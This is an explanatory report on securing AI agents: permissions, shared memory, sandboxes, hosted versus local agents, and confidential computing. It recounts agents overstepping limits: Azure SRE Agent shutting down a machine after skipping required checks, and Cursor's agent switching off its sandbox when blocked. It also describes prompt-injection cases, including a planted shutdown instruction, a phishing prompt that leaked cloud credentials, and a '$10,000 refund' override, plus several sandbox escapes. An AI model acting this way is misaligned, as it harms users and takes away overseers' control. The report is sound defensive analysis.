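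Azure SRE Agent already combines its own authority with a person's, but it uses on-behalf-of tokens to extend its permissions. According to Microsoft's *Agent Permissions*, each agent has its own identity, and the customer decides which resource groups that identity can read or change. The agent tries this identity first for every action, including chat requests. If the identity lacks a permission, the agent asks to use a person's credentials, and only users with the Administrator role can approve. During a long investigation, the borrowed token covers every operation in that task, so one approval can authorise more than the command the administrator saw.

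### Roles that apply before the model runs

Microsoft's rule for shared agents is that the environment may narrow the caller's authority, but the agent may never widen it. A session may perform only actions that the caller is allowed to cause and the environment also permits. The platform determines both sets of actions before the model reads anything, so instructions planted in the model's input cannot enlarge either set.

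The caller's role determines which tools and MCP servers the platform mounts, which resources the sandbox can reach, which memory the session can read or write, which credentials the proxy may inject, and which actions need approval. Suppose a junior engineer and an administrator both ask why a server is slow, and its log contains a planted instruction to shut it down. The platform could leave the shutdown tool out of the engineer's session, so the model couldn't call it. If the administrator's session includes the tool, the approval step has to block the request.

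Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions* lists four roles for the product:

| Role | Chat | Upload shared documents | Manage scheduled tasks | Build custom agents | Approve actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | Read only | No | No | No | No |
| Standard User | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Author | Read only | No | No | Yes | No |
| Administrator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The server enforces these limits even if the web page shows a button that the user has no right to use. According to Microsoft, ordinary users can chat without changing the agent's shared behaviour, but Standard Users can upload documents that the agent consults for everyone. Authors cannot connect a code repository through the web page, but they can through Azure's general management interface, which checks a different permission. Microsoft calls this split intentional but "surprising in practice".

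Because the agent uses its own identity first, a Standard User can presumably have it read logs that the user could not open directly. The rule therefore holds only if "authority" means a person's role on the agent, not their own permissions in Azure. A customer who wants the stricter meaning would have to limit the agent's identity to what every Standard User may see, or run a separate agent for each group.

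Roles also depend on the platform checking which organisation a caller belongs to. In April 2026 Microsoft disclosed a flaw in the gateway that streams Azure SRE Agent's activity. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-29903 · Microsoft · Azure Sre Agent* (2026), the gateway checked that a caller's token was valid but not that the caller was authorised for that customer. People from other organisations could silently watch commands, chats, credentials and the model's reasoning in real time.

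### Shared memory

Microsoft warns that a low-privilege user can get around roles by teaching a shared agent something that a more privileged session later relies on. Azure SRE Agent stores a lot that such a user could influence. According to Microsoft's *Memory & Knowledge*, the agent reviews each conversation after 30 minutes of inactivity and indexes the symptoms, the cause and the steps that worked. It also writes notes as it works. One file, a summary of the customer's systems of about 2,000 characters, goes into the system prompt of every conversation. When a resource has a problem, the agent looks first at past sessions about that resource.

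Suppose an agent saves a note from a Standard User's conversation that a server is a spare and safe to shut down. The user may be mistaken, or a poisoned log may have misled the agent. Weeks later, an administrator asks the agent to cut costs. The agent finds the note and proposes shutting down the server, and the administrator approves. Neither person exceeded their role, but someone who could not approve a shutdown chose which server to shut down, much as the Tymshare customer chose which file a more privileged compiler would write to.

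The platform wrongly assumes that whoever wrote a memory was entitled to influence the session that reads it. It could record the writer's role with each note and load into privileged sessions only notes from equally privileged people. But first responders do much of the diagnosing, and the administrator would lose their lessons. Azure SRE Agent does link each automatic lesson to the conversation that produced it, so a suspicious administrator can check where it came from.

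Memory can also belong to one person, as it does in a comparable operations agent described in Observe's *AI SRE persistent memories*. Microsoft recommends separate memory for each user in a different agent design, and lists leaks between users, unclear ownership and unintended reuse as risks of shared memory. But colleagues with separate memories each have to teach the agent the same things.

*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter separation. One lasting agent keeps the user's profile and never deals with outside services. For each task it creates a temporary agent, which receives only the information the task needs and disappears when the task ends. A filter checks the temporary agent's answer before the lasting agent reads it. A planted instruction therefore lasts no longer than its task, unless it passes the filter. Azure SRE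 Agent keeps much of the information this design would discard, because its makers want it to learn from each incident.

### Reports from helper agents

Many agents hand part of a task to sub-agents and read their reports. This can keep untrusted text away from the main agent, because the sub-agent reads the web page or log and returns only the facts. But Anthropic warns that if the main agent trusts a sub-agent's report more than raw tool output because it came from "us", a planted instruction gains credibility by passing through the sub-agent.

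Pillar Security found this problem in the automation around Google's Agent Development Kit, a toolkit for building agents. PointGuard AI's *Google ADK Lets Low-Trust Agents Influence Privileged Automation* explains that a public-facing agent read code changes proposed by strangers, and a second agent, which had more authority to review, approve or act on changes, accepted its conclusions. An attacker could use this to reach credentials and tamper with proposed changes, according to the OECD's *AI Agent-to-Agent Attack Exposes Security Flaws in Google's ADK for Python* (2026). Pillar Security told Google in June 2026, and Google fixed the problem in July and deleted the vulnerable workflows.

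A system can limit the harm by restricting what a report may contain. In a Google design for handling warranty claims, one agent receives a serial number, reads the free-form warranty terms and returns only a simple status such as "Covered". Misleading text in the terms could still produce the wrong status, but it could not pass an instruction to the next agent. The next agent also loses any detail the status cannot express.

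Checks on the main agent also have to cover its child agents. In Azure SRE Agent, administrators can attach hooks to inspect tool calls. According to Microsoft's *Agent Hooks*, hooks set for the whole agent check the launch of a child agent but do not apply within the child's own loop. An administrator who assumes they do may leave the child able to run a command that the main agent cannot.

### Pipelines with more power than the agent

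A build pipeline that starts after a push may hold production credentials that the agent lacks. The agent can write a script and trigger the pipeline that runs it, causing changes that its own sandbox would block. Goel calls this privilege amplification. An agent that chains several triggers may also skip the approval steps that normally precede a deployment. In one of Goel's scenarios, an agent reading a proposed change follows malicious instructions in the code comments and triggers a workflow that deploys to production without approval.

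Permission to trigger a pipeline should count as permission to do everything the pipeline can do. A Standard User's session should therefore not be able to start a deployment pipeline unless the user could deploy directly. Microsoft's one-way rule does not help if the designers count triggering the pipeline as one small permission.

### An authorised action that was wrong

Azure SRE Agent acted with its own authority when it shut down a virtual machine without completing the required safety checks. Microsoft had instructed the agent to deallocate virtual machines, which stops them and releases their hardware, only after five checks. In one run, the logging service became unavailable after the third check. The agent should have stopped and asked a person, but it found a past case in memory in which deallocation had been safe and went ahead. It had permission to shut down the machine, and the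 command took a path that the approval policy did not intercept. Even an accurate memory could have misled the agent, because it used an old result in place of the two missing ones.

Microsoft could put a person in front of every change, let a separate guard judge the risk, or write a fixed rule.

#### Approval for everything

Microsoft's current policy of holding every change for approval would have stopped the shutdown if it had covered the path the command took. But the policy treats restarting a test machine the same as shutting down a critical one, and people who get many approval requests stop reading them closely.

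According to Microsoft's *Run Modes*, Review mode asks for approval only before Azure infrastructure operations, not before "every change". Emails, Teams messages and queries to outside data sources go ahead without approval unless the customer adds other controls. Incident response plans and scheduled tasks start out in Autonomous mode, in which the agent acts without waiting for approval. A Standard User who creates a task through the programming interface cannot choose a less restrictive mode than the agent's general setting, but the product checks this only when the task is created. If an administrator later tightens the general setting, existing tasks apparently keep their old mode.

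Microsoft advises customers to start in Review mode, observe the agent for two to four weeks, and then switch to Autonomous mode for the patterns they always approve. A long run of approvals doesn't show that an action is safe unless the people approving it were checking.

#### Approval by risk

Microsoft is building a guard that runs outside the agent's reasoning and scores each proposed action by its operation, target and evidence. It may let a restart go ahead on a disposable test machine but hold it for a person on a system that others depend on, and it holds any action whose evidence is missing or made up. The shutdown should have waited, because two of its five checks were missing. The guard would also let an alert start an investigation with nobody present, because the agent would pause only at the steps that need a person.

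A guard that uses a model to score risk will sometimes be wrong. By Anthropic's figures, the classifier that decides which commands need no approval in Claude Code's auto mode blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and catches about 83% of overeager actions, so roughly one in six gets through. Anthropic regards the classifier as an extra layer inside a sandbox. One miss in six may be tolerable if the worst result is a damaged working copy, but not if it is the loss of a production database. The guard also has to gather its own evidence, because an agent that had misread the situation could repeat the mistake in its account of the five checks.

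#### Fixed rules and a $10,000 refund

A fixed rule gives the same result however persuasive the request is. Saboo and Dong (2026), in *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit*, demonstrate this with a customer-support agent that calculates refunds and writes them to a database. A customer with a $149 order tells it to ignore its instructions, refund $10,000 and run a script that prints the server's environment variables. Saboo and Dong add three layers of protection outside the model rather than rely on a prompt instruction not to refund more than the order total. The agent signs every database write with its own key, generated code runs in a gVisor sandbox without network access, and a gateway applies fixed rules to prompts, database queries and replies.

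Of the three, only the gateway affects whether the refund is right. The sandbox keeps the script from accessing the server's secrets. The signature reveals when someone changes a $149 refund to $10,000 directly in the database, but it is still valid if the manipulated agent writes $10,000 itself.

A fixed rule's usefulness depends on what it compares, as the gateway's sample code shows. One check searches prompts for a list of suspicious phrases, and it would let the example attack through because the attack contains none of them in the listed wording. A later check would block the refund because it rejects any update to the orders table that does not include the text "149.00". This works because the demonstration uses a single order at that price. The check would also reject a correct refund on an $80 order, or the reduced refund that the agent is supposed to calculate after a restocking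 deduction, because it never looks up the order or compares two amounts.

The code is only an illustration, and the flaw is easy to fix. The gateway can read the order total from the database and reject any larger refund, whatever the customer writes. The agent might still refund $149 for goods that were never damaged, since no fixed rule can inspect the goods.

A similar rule would have prevented the virtual-machine shutdown. A program outside the agent's reach could refuse to shut down a machine unless all five checks had passed within the last few minutes. Azure SRE Agent supports such rules through policies that allow, deny or require approval for each tool, and hooks that can examine a call's arguments and context. But someone has to foresee the action and write the condition. Microsoft promotes the agent as better than scripts because it can respond to the same symptom with a restart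 in one case and more capacity in another. An agent that chooses this way will sometimes choose a response that nobody wrote a rule for.

### Limits on resources and judgements about actions

All of the earlier boundaries limit what an agent can reach. Microsoft describes its design as "the environment is the policy", and in some systems a limit on resources can replace a judgement about each action. If an agent can reach only test machines that a script can rebuild, which one it shuts down does not matter much. Anthropic similarly says that a company can deploy an agent with read-only database access far more widely than one that can write to production. People still have to judge what the agent may reach, but they do so once, in advance, instead of hundreds of times during an incident.

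The counterargument is that a resource limit cannot grant a permission only when the evidence is sound. Azure SRE Agent needs the same permission to shut down a machine correctly as it used to shut one down wrongly. Without that permission, it can recommend a repair but not carry it out. Microsoft had already isolated the agent's code, network and credentials when it began work on the risk-scoring guard.

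The first argument is right about agents whose worst permitted mistake the company can tolerate, and the second is right about agents that change production systems. A company can move many tasks into the first group, for instance by capping an agent's total daily refunds or by letting it restart machines but not delete them. For the remaining tasks, a fixed condition is the safest choice wherever someone can state one, because a cleverly worded message cannot change it. Human review and risk scores are for the decisions that nobody can reduce to a condition. Microsoft expects better models to let more of those decisions go ahead without review, but it still uses the controls to determine which ones.

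## Running the agent on the user's own machine

A local agent starts with access to everything its user can reach, including the files, programs and logins already on the computer. Its designers therefore have to decide what access to take away, whereas a shared cloud agent starts with none and its owners decide what to add.

People accept the risks of running an agent on their own machine because the access is useful. Anthropic says the container where claude.ai runs code can do very little damage, but it gives Claude no lasting workspace and no access to the user's files. A local agent can edit files in place and work with a database that runs only on that computer. The files don't have to go into a provider's storage, although the model's provider still receives whatever the agent reads unless the model also runs locally. Users can read a local tool's code and keep using a version they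 have checked. Companies also already have security software on their employees' computers. According to CrowdStrike's *What Security Teams Need to Know About OpenClaw, the AI Super Agent*, the company's product can list installations of this popular local agent on a customer's machines.

### OpenClaw and the user's full privileges

That agent, OpenClaw, is an open-source assistant that people instruct through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot. In March 2026 it overtook every other software project on GitHub in stars, and by late April it had more than 360,000, according to *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026).

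OpenClaw runs with the rights of the user's account when it calls the model, runs tools, loads extensions and stores logins. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* that every stage has the same privileges, so no internal boundary contains a fault in any one of them. OpenClaw also stores API keys and login tokens in unencrypted files, which a script like the one in the poisoned-log example could read without breaking into anything. Users can have OpenClaw run commands in a container, but Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) found in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* that OpenClaw never enforced this isolation itself, and that the strength of the isolation depended on how the container software was set up.

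According to OpenClaw's security guide, the design assumes that each gateway, the program that connects the agent to its messaging apps and tools, serves one trusted person. The guide recommends separate gateways and credentials for people who don't trust each other. Assuming one trusted user is reasonable for a personal assistant, but the assistant also reads messages and web pages from strangers, and many owners have made their gateways reachable from the internet.

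Suwansathit and colleagues sorted 470 security advisories filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. Of these, 121 concerned the gateway and 119 concerned the connections to messaging platforms. Many of the messaging flaws came from identifying senders by details they could change. Another 77 advisories concerned the check on which commands the agent may run. The check relied on a command's text to determine what it does, but a shell accepts many spellings of the same command. Fixing one part at a time doesn't solve the problem, because each part decides separately whom to trust. Three of the flaws, none rated critical, together allowed a complete takeover of the machine.

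Zhang and colleagues collected 446 advisories from the same project, so the two totals overlap. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) instead examines complaints from users and developers, and identifies 521 instances of 59 types of security weakness in 162 Reddit posts and 180 GitHub issues. The researchers did not confirm that an attacker could exploit each reported weakness. Some reports describe harm without an attacker. For example, when a user asks OpenClaw to debug a project, it may read the passwords in the settings files and repeat them in its answer.

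OpenClaw's fame attracted many of the people who found these flaws, and its code is open. A cloud provider can often fix a flaw without announcing it. The totals therefore show how many ways there were to break into a program that has its user's full privileges, but not whether OpenClaw has more flaws than a hosted agent.

#### Installations open to the internet

Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports that the number of installations visible from the internet rose from about 1,000 to 21,639 in less than a week at the end of January 2026, though most still asked for an access token. In February another company, SecurityScorecard, found 40,214, of which 12,812 would let an attacker take control of the machine, according to Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable*. Part of the difference is due to method, since SecurityScorecard found 24,034 by searching page titles and the rest by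 matching the site's icon. The company's figures for the vulnerable share also vary, with 35.4% in its own *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* and 63% in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*.

Li and colleagues report that by late March about 500,000 installations were reachable from the internet and more than 15,000 had known flaws that allowed a takeover. The total had grown about twelvefold since February, while the number open to takeover had barely changed. Newer versions may have been safer, but the counts come from different scans and may not be comparable.

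Researchers disagree about who is to blame for the exposure. Censys says that by default OpenClaw accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, and that its developers recommend an encrypted tunnel for remote use. SecurityScorecard says the default accepts connections from anywhere. Li and colleagues agree with Censys about the default but say misconfigured containers and cloud servers often override it.

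Keeping the gateway private did not fully protect it either. Early versions trusted connections from the same computer, and a web page open in the user's browser could make such a connection, so one malicious link could give a stranger control of the agent. Version 2026.1.29 fixed the flaw.

Many of these "local" agents ran on rented cloud servers. Censys found at least 30% of them on Alibaba Cloud, although it warns that its view may be skewed, and SecurityScorecard found 45%. An owner who installs OpenClaw on a rented server gets a cloud computer without the separate harness, credential broker or network filter that a managed agent service might include.

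#### Skills from strangers

Users extend OpenClaw with skills, which are packages of instructions and code from a marketplace called ClawHub. At first, anyone whose GitHub account was at least a week old could publish one. The security company Koi Security found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, and later reports raised the total to 1,184. Some stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. Others contained only plain-language instructions to the agent, which a scanner looking for malicious code can miss. Checking every skill before installing it was unrealistic for many users, since OpenClaw's appeal was that people without technical knowledge could use it.

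Microsoft advises against running OpenClaw on standard personal or company computers, according to TechRadar's *The math is simple*. Li and colleagues report that Microsoft recommends at least a dedicated virtual machine and accounts with few privileges. They also compared eight agent platforms. Only OpenClaw was designed for the user's device, and it lacked enterprise-grade security, such as role-based permissions and audit logs. Because the comparison included only one local agent, it is weak evidence of what local agents could achieve.

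### Claude Code moves from approval to a sandbox

Claude Code also runs in its user's account, but at launch it had to ask before it wrote a file, ran a shell command or used the network. Anthropic thought this could work because most users were developers who could judge a command. Anthropic saw them lose interest within weeks, and its usage data showed that they approved about 93% of the requests. Microsoft found that most OpenClaw users similarly choose "allow always".

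Anthropic then added a sandbox that the operating system enforces, using Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Commands in the sandbox can read files, but they can write only in the project folder and have no network access by default. Claude Code can run these commands without asking because they can do little harm, which cut permission prompts by 84%. The figure doesn't measure how many attacks the sandbox prevented, but it suggests that most prompts had concerned actions a fixed rule could handle.

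An operating-system rule also covers more than a prompt does. According to NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, a harness can inspect a command before it starts but can't see or control the other programs the command launches. The operating system applies its rules to those programs too. NVIDIA also thinks it inadequate to let a user approve a risky action once and have the agent repeat it without asking.

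Anthropic's data suggest that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often while it works. Interrupting depends on noticing when the agent goes wrong, which gets harder as commands become longer and one person runs several agents.

#### Code that ran before the user agreed

When a developer opens a folder for the first time, Claude Code asks whether to trust it. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of code that ran before the user had agreed. In the simplest case, a developer downloads a repository to review someone's proposed change. The repository includes a settings file with a hook, a command that Claude Code runs automatically at certain moments. Claude Code read the project's settings while starting up, so the hook ran before the trust question appeared.

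The harness assumed that files on the user's disk came from the user. Anthropic has since changed it to wait for the user's consent before reading or acting on a project's settings. Sandboxing the agent's commands might not have helped because, as NVIDIA notes, agents often run hooks outside the sandbox.

#### An attack that the user typed

Consent also failed in Anthropic's phishing exercise. An employee received a friendly email asking for help running a prompt and pasted the whole text into Claude Code, which sent out the employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic remarks that a human contractor given the same instructions would have done the same.

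Claude Code's sandbox blocks network access by default, which would have stopped the transfer. But it still lets the agent read files, so a user who allows a network connection may also let secrets out through it.

The prompt nearly spread by itself. When staff discussed it on Anthropic's internal chat, someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read that chat. The team added distinctive text to the conversation so they would notice if an agent picked up the instructions.

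### Cowork's virtual machine

Anthropic doesn't expect office workers to judge shell commands, so Claude Cowork runs generated code in a full virtual machine on the user's computer. The user decides which folder to share with the virtual machine.

Cowork mounts that folder, which makes it appear inside the virtual machine. A mount can allow reading only, reading and writing, or reading and writing without deletion, and a company's administrators can restrict which folders employees may share. Cowork has to follow any symbolic links in a path, which are files that point to another location, before it approves the path. Otherwise, a link inside an approved folder could lead to a folder that nobody had approved.

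The user's credentials stay in the computer's keychain, the operating system's protected store for passwords. The virtual machine receives a token with narrower permissions that works for one session, and revoking it doesn't affect the user's own login.

#### A folder boundary in the wrong place

Anthropic said that in the first version of Cowork, the virtual machine could see only the chosen folder and Claude's settings folder. In July 2026, Accomplish AI found that on Macs Cowork shared the entire disk with the virtual machine, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Cowork Flaw Could Let AI Agent Escape Its VM* (2026). Cowork relied on the Linux system inside the virtual machine to hide the rest of the disk from ordinary programs. A flaw in the Linux kernel let the agent become that system's administrator and then read and write files all over the Mac without a permission prompt.

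Software inside the virtual machine enforced the protection, so it was not an explicit boundary, although it looked like one. Fixing one kernel flaw leaves the protection vulnerable to the next. If the Mac shared only the chosen folders, even an administrator inside the virtual machine could not open the Mac's other folders.

Accomplish AI estimated that the problem affected about 500,000 people who ran Cowork locally. Anthropic closed the report as informative and issued no fix. By default, the newest version already ran in the cloud, where the Mac's disk is absent, but people who chose local sessions remained exposed.

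#### Security software can't see in

Companies often install endpoint detection and response software, which monitors the programs on each computer for signs of an attack. When companies asked Anthropic why theirs could not monitor what Cowork was doing, Anthropic answered that Cowork runs inside a virtual machine. The software detects the virtual machine as a single process and can't inspect the programs or files inside it.

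Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that these do not replace live monitoring. Being able to use existing security software is therefore only a limited reason to run an agent locally. Such software can monitor OpenClaw because OpenClaw runs beside the user's other programs, but running there also lets OpenClaw do a lot of damage. Even with that monitoring, SecurityScorecard warns, an attacker using the agent's access can look like the agent doing its job.

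Researchers at the security company Armadin raised the same concern about Windows. According to SC Media's *Researchers detail attack chain escaping Anthropic’s Claude Cowork sandbox* (2026), a program already running on the PC could become administrator inside Cowork's virtual machine and remove its network limits. Anthropic did not consider this a security issue, because the attacker must already be able to run code on the computer. That attacker could presumably read the user's files without Cowork, but the virtual machine would also give them a place to work that an employer's security software can't inspect.

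### Trusted programs outside the sandbox

A sandbox on the user's machine usually lets the agent write in the project folder, since the user wants the results. Other programs on the computer also read that folder. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes the seven escapes that Pillar Security found in four coding tools, and in almost all of them the agent itself stayed within its sandbox's limits.

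Cursor ran its agent in a sandbox but let it change a project's own copy of the Python interpreter, the program that runs Python code. Cursor's Python extension, which ran outside the sandbox, started that interpreter to identify it, so any code the agent had put there ran with the user's permissions.

| Assumption that failed | Findings | Product | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of forbidden operations can cover everything an operating system allows | 1 | Google's Antigravity | Google lowered the severity |
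| Files in the project folder are only data | 4 | Cursor (3), Antigravity (1) | Cursor fixed its three; Google lowered the severity of the other |
| A command's name shows whether it is safe | 1 | Codex | OpenAI fixed it and paid a reward |
| Confining the agent also confines the background services it can contact | 1 | Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI | Fixed |

Google judged the Antigravity findings hard to exploit because the user must first trust a malicious project. According to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*, Google did not patch them. Pillar Security, which sells protection for such tools, considers opening an unfamiliar repository an everyday risk for developers. Developers have long known that a downloaded project can contain hostile code. With an agent, a project the user wrote and trusts can also become hostile during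 the session.

Cohen and colleagues want products to record which files the agent wrote and to run helper programs under the agent's own restrictions. NVIDIA's simpler rule is that the agent must never be able to change configuration files, even with the user's approval, so only the user can edit them, by hand. The rule covers hooks and settings but would not by itself protect a Python interpreter.

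#### Browsers built into coding assistants

Some coding assistants have a built-in browser so that the agent can see a web page or preview a project. In October 2026 the company Forever Security reported flaws in five of them, according to Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex*. An ordinary browser doesn't let a page run commands on the computer or choose what the address bar shows, and it doesn't let a local file read other files. All five products had relaxed these rules to suit the agent, and in each product, one of the rules failed.

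In Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop, a file in a malicious project could read the rest of the disk after the user clicked one link offered by the assistant. In GitHub Copilot, a page could show a false address over a fake login form. In Cursor, a page could pass the agent a hidden command, which the user then approved with one key. When Cursor's sandbox blocked the command, the agent turned the sandbox off and tried again, although nothing on the page told it to. The attack did not always work, but the sandbox is not an explicit boundary if the agent can turn it off.

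Cursor and GitHub fixed their flaws in October, but Codex and VS Code had no fix by 29 October. Microsoft and Anthropic declined the reports because the user must first agree to trust the project, although Anthropic accepted a report that another company, Noma Security, filed a day later. Forever Security had heard nothing from OpenAI. Its researcher Gal Weizman said assistants are unusable in projects the user doesn't trust, "so everyone just hits 'Trust'". If he is right, the trust prompt is better at shielding vendors from blame than at protecting users. The prompt also covers too much, since a user who agrees to let an agent edit a project has not obviously agreed to let a file in it read the whole disk.

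### Which failures the cloud would have prevented

Only some of these failures stop mattering if the agent never touches the user's computer, though advocates of cloud agents can argue that all of them do.

| Failure on the user's machine | With the agent in a cloud sandbox |
|---|---|
| Code in Cowork's virtual machine reaches the whole Mac disk | Stopped, since the disk is absent |
| Built-in browser reads the whole disk | Stopped, if the browser runs in the sandbox too |
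| A trusted program acts on a file the agent wrote | Mostly stopped, but can return when the user downloads the work |
| Project settings run too early | Moved into the sandbox, with the project's code and any secrets there |
| Phishing prompt takes cloud credentials | Moved to whatever credentials the customer has put in the sandbox |
| Malicious skill | Moved into the sandbox and any accounts the agent can use |
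| Page shows a false address | Left alone if the user still types the password |
| Control page open to the internet | Left alone on a rented server |
| Planted instructions mislead the agent | Left alone |

The failures that cloud hosting prevents depended on something on the computer that was unrelated to the task. A company's cloud sandbox doesn't contain the employee's login keys or family photographs unless someone copies them there. Clearing a laptop of unrelated data to the same degree is hard because people keep adding more.

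Failures that move to the cloud can still be serious. Suppose the phishing prompt had gone to a cloud agent whose customer kept a database password in an environment variable. The employee's laptop would have been safe, but the attacker could have requested the password instead. Whether the password left the sandbox would depend on the network rules, and Cursor's cloud agents can reach any address by default. Removing the secret or blocking network access would have protected the laptop just as well.

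Files an agent writes in the cloud can also cause problems on a developer's own machine. A changed Python interpreter would probably stay in the sandbox, because developers rarely include one in a proposed change. A new hook in the project's settings might be included, and could run when a colleague opens the project in a local editor. A reviewer would have a chance to notice the hook first, whereas on a laptop another program may act on the file seconds after the agent writes it.

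Instructions hidden in a log or document mislead the model wherever it runs. Files left Cowork's local virtual machine through an approved domain that Anthropic's cloud agents also contact. A cloud agent connected to a person's email, code and documents can already reach much of what a thief would want from their laptop.

An empty machine with few credentials offers most of the same protection whether it is local or in the cloud. A user can create one locally, as Microsoft recommends for OpenClaw. A user who puts OpenClaw on a rented server with all of their passwords loses that advantage. The cloud's practical benefit is that the provider supplies an empty machine every time, so the protection doesn't depend on the user's discipline.

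### Local tools and remote ones

Both kinds of agent use tools that other people wrote, often through MCP servers. Users can download and run these servers locally, or connect to ones that another organisation hosts. Anthropic and the security researchers at Unit 42 emphasise opposite risks.

Anthropic stresses that a remote tool can change at any time after the user approves it. With a local tool, the user can read the code and pin the version so that it stays the same. Anthropic keeps reviewing the tools in its own directory, and says users should treat any other remote tool as untrusted and try it on fake data first.

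Unit 42's *Navigating Security Tradeoffs of AI Agents* notes that many useful MCP servers that people install locally are open-source projects whose maintainers they don't know. If an attacker takes over such a project, everyone who installs the next update gets the attacker's code, an attack called a rug pull. Unit 42 therefore considers a remote server, such as GitHub's own, safer if the user trusts the organisation that runs it. A company that must use a local server should analyse its code before installing it and again at every update.

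Much of the disagreement depends on how the user handles updates. A local tool that updates itself can change after approval, just like a remote one. Pinning the version prevents that but delays security fixes until someone checks the new version. Anthropic's advice therefore suits a company whose staff will check each update, while Unit 42's suits people who would otherwise install whatever is newest.

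Checking the code is also difficult. Zhang and colleagues tested two widely used code scanners on 217 published OpenClaw flaws. With their standard security rules, one scanner found 21.7% of the flaws and the other found 13.8%. Rules written for local agents raised those rates to 66.8% and 75.1%, respectively, but on current code they also produced many false alarms that people had to sort through. These were accidental flaws in a well-studied program, so a tool whose author wants to hide something would probably be harder to check.

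The two kinds of tool also differ in how much harm they can do. In Cowork, local MCP servers run outside the virtual machine, so a malicious one runs like any other program the user installs. Anthropic moved them out because they were harder to audit inside, broke when the virtual machine updated, and in some cases had to work with other programs on the computer. A remote server never runs code on the user's machine, but it can read everything the agent sends it and can return planted instructions. Even if GitHub's server is sound, it can return a stranger's file that contains such instructions, so Anthropic inspects what tools return as well as the tools themselves.

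Someone whose code is already on GitHub needs to extend little new trust to use GitHub's remote server, but an unknown company's remote server would receive data that the company did not have before. A downloaded tool can keep that data on the user's machine, but only if its code does what the user thinks it does or a sandbox stops it from sending the data elsewhere.

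## Whether the cloud operator must be trusted

Moving an agent off the user's machine puts its data on the cloud operator's. On an ordinary cloud server, the hypervisor, the program that runs the virtual machines, can read and change all of their memory. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a primer on hardware that removes this access, points out that anyone with enough privilege on the server also has it, including the operator's staff and an intruder who takes over the hypervisor. Running the agent in an ordinary microVM does not remove this access.

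The operator of a cloud agent has access to nearly everything the agent handles. Prompts, files and tool results pass through the harness's memory, and the session log stays in the operator's storage. Encrypting data on disk and on the network does not hide it from the operator, because the harness has to decrypt the text before the model can use it. Even a credential broker, which the operator runs, needs the key in readable form to add it to a request.

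A break-in at the operator can also do more damage than one on a user's computer, because an intruder in a shared session store or credential vault may get the data of every customer who uses it rather than one user's. Even a small mistake by the operator can expose one customer to another, as the missing check in Azure SRE Agent's gateway did.

Providers limit the risk with background checks, access audits and separate networks. Asad and colleagues, who work at Confidential.ai, object that these controls govern how people behave but do not remove the hypervisor's access.

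### A virtual machine that its host cannot read

Confidential computing uses hardware to keep data secret while a program works on it. AMD's SEV-SNP protects a whole virtual machine, and Intel's TDX does much the same. In SEV-SNP, a small separate processor on the chip creates a random encryption key for each virtual machine and loads it into the memory controller, the circuit that moves data between the chip and the memory. Data leaves the chip encrypted, and the hypervisor never has the key. The chip also encrypts the virtual machine's registers, the processor's working storage, whenever the hypervisor takes control.

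Encryption alone would not stop tampering. The hypervisor decides which physical memory each virtual machine uses, so it could replace some data with an old copy even without being able to read it. SEV-SNP therefore keeps a table of which virtual machine owns each page of memory, and the processor checks the table when a program accesses the page. If the hypervisor has swapped a page, the virtual machine gets an error.

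The virtual machine still depends on the hypervisor for processor time, disks and the network. It requests these through a shared page of memory that contains only what the hypervisor needs to handle them. The hypervisor can still see the timing of requests and all disk and network traffic, so software inside the virtual machine has to encrypt that traffic. The hypervisor can also shut the virtual machine down at any time, and SEV-SNP does not prevent this.

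A customer also needs evidence that the protected virtual machine exists and runs the expected software. Attestation supplies it as a signed report. While the virtual machine loads, the secure processor computes a fingerprint, called a measurement, one page at a time:

`new value = SHA-384(old value, SHA-384(page), address, page type, permissions)`

SHA-384 turns any data into a short value that nobody can practically reproduce from different data. Each step of the measurement includes the value from the previous step, so changing a byte or the loading order changes the final measurement. The secure processor puts the measurement in a report and signs it with a key derived from a secret in the chip. The customer checks the signature against AMD's certificates and compares the measurement with the expected value. To rule out an old report, the customer sends a random number that the new report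 must include. The report can also include a fingerprint of the virtual machine's own encryption key, which proves that the customer's secure connection ends inside that machine.

The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. For SEV-SNP, it includes AMD's manufacturing and signing keys, the secure processor's firmware, and the software inside the virtual machine. It excludes the hypervisor, the host's operating system, the operator's administrators, and other customers.

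The customer must also trust whoever houses the running server, because SEV-SNP's security depends on that party not physically attacking the chip. In today's clouds, that is usually the company that runs the hypervisor. The customer therefore still has to trust the operator not to attack the chip in its data centre, even though it no longer has to trust the operator's software.

### Omega puts many agents in one protected machine

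The simplest way to protect cloud agents from the operator is to give each one its own confidential virtual machine. In *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025) found that each machine took 18.12 seconds to boot, compared with about one second for an ordinary Firecracker microVM in Segarra and colleagues' tests. AMD's hardware also allows only about 500 such machines per server. Standard confidential machines leave the memory of graphics processors (GPUs), where models run, open to the hypervisor, and they don't separate an agent from the harness inside the same machine.

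The researchers, at the Technical University of Munich and in Lisbon, designed a system called Omega that puts many agents in one confidential machine. It separates them with three privilege levels that the AMD chip enforces:

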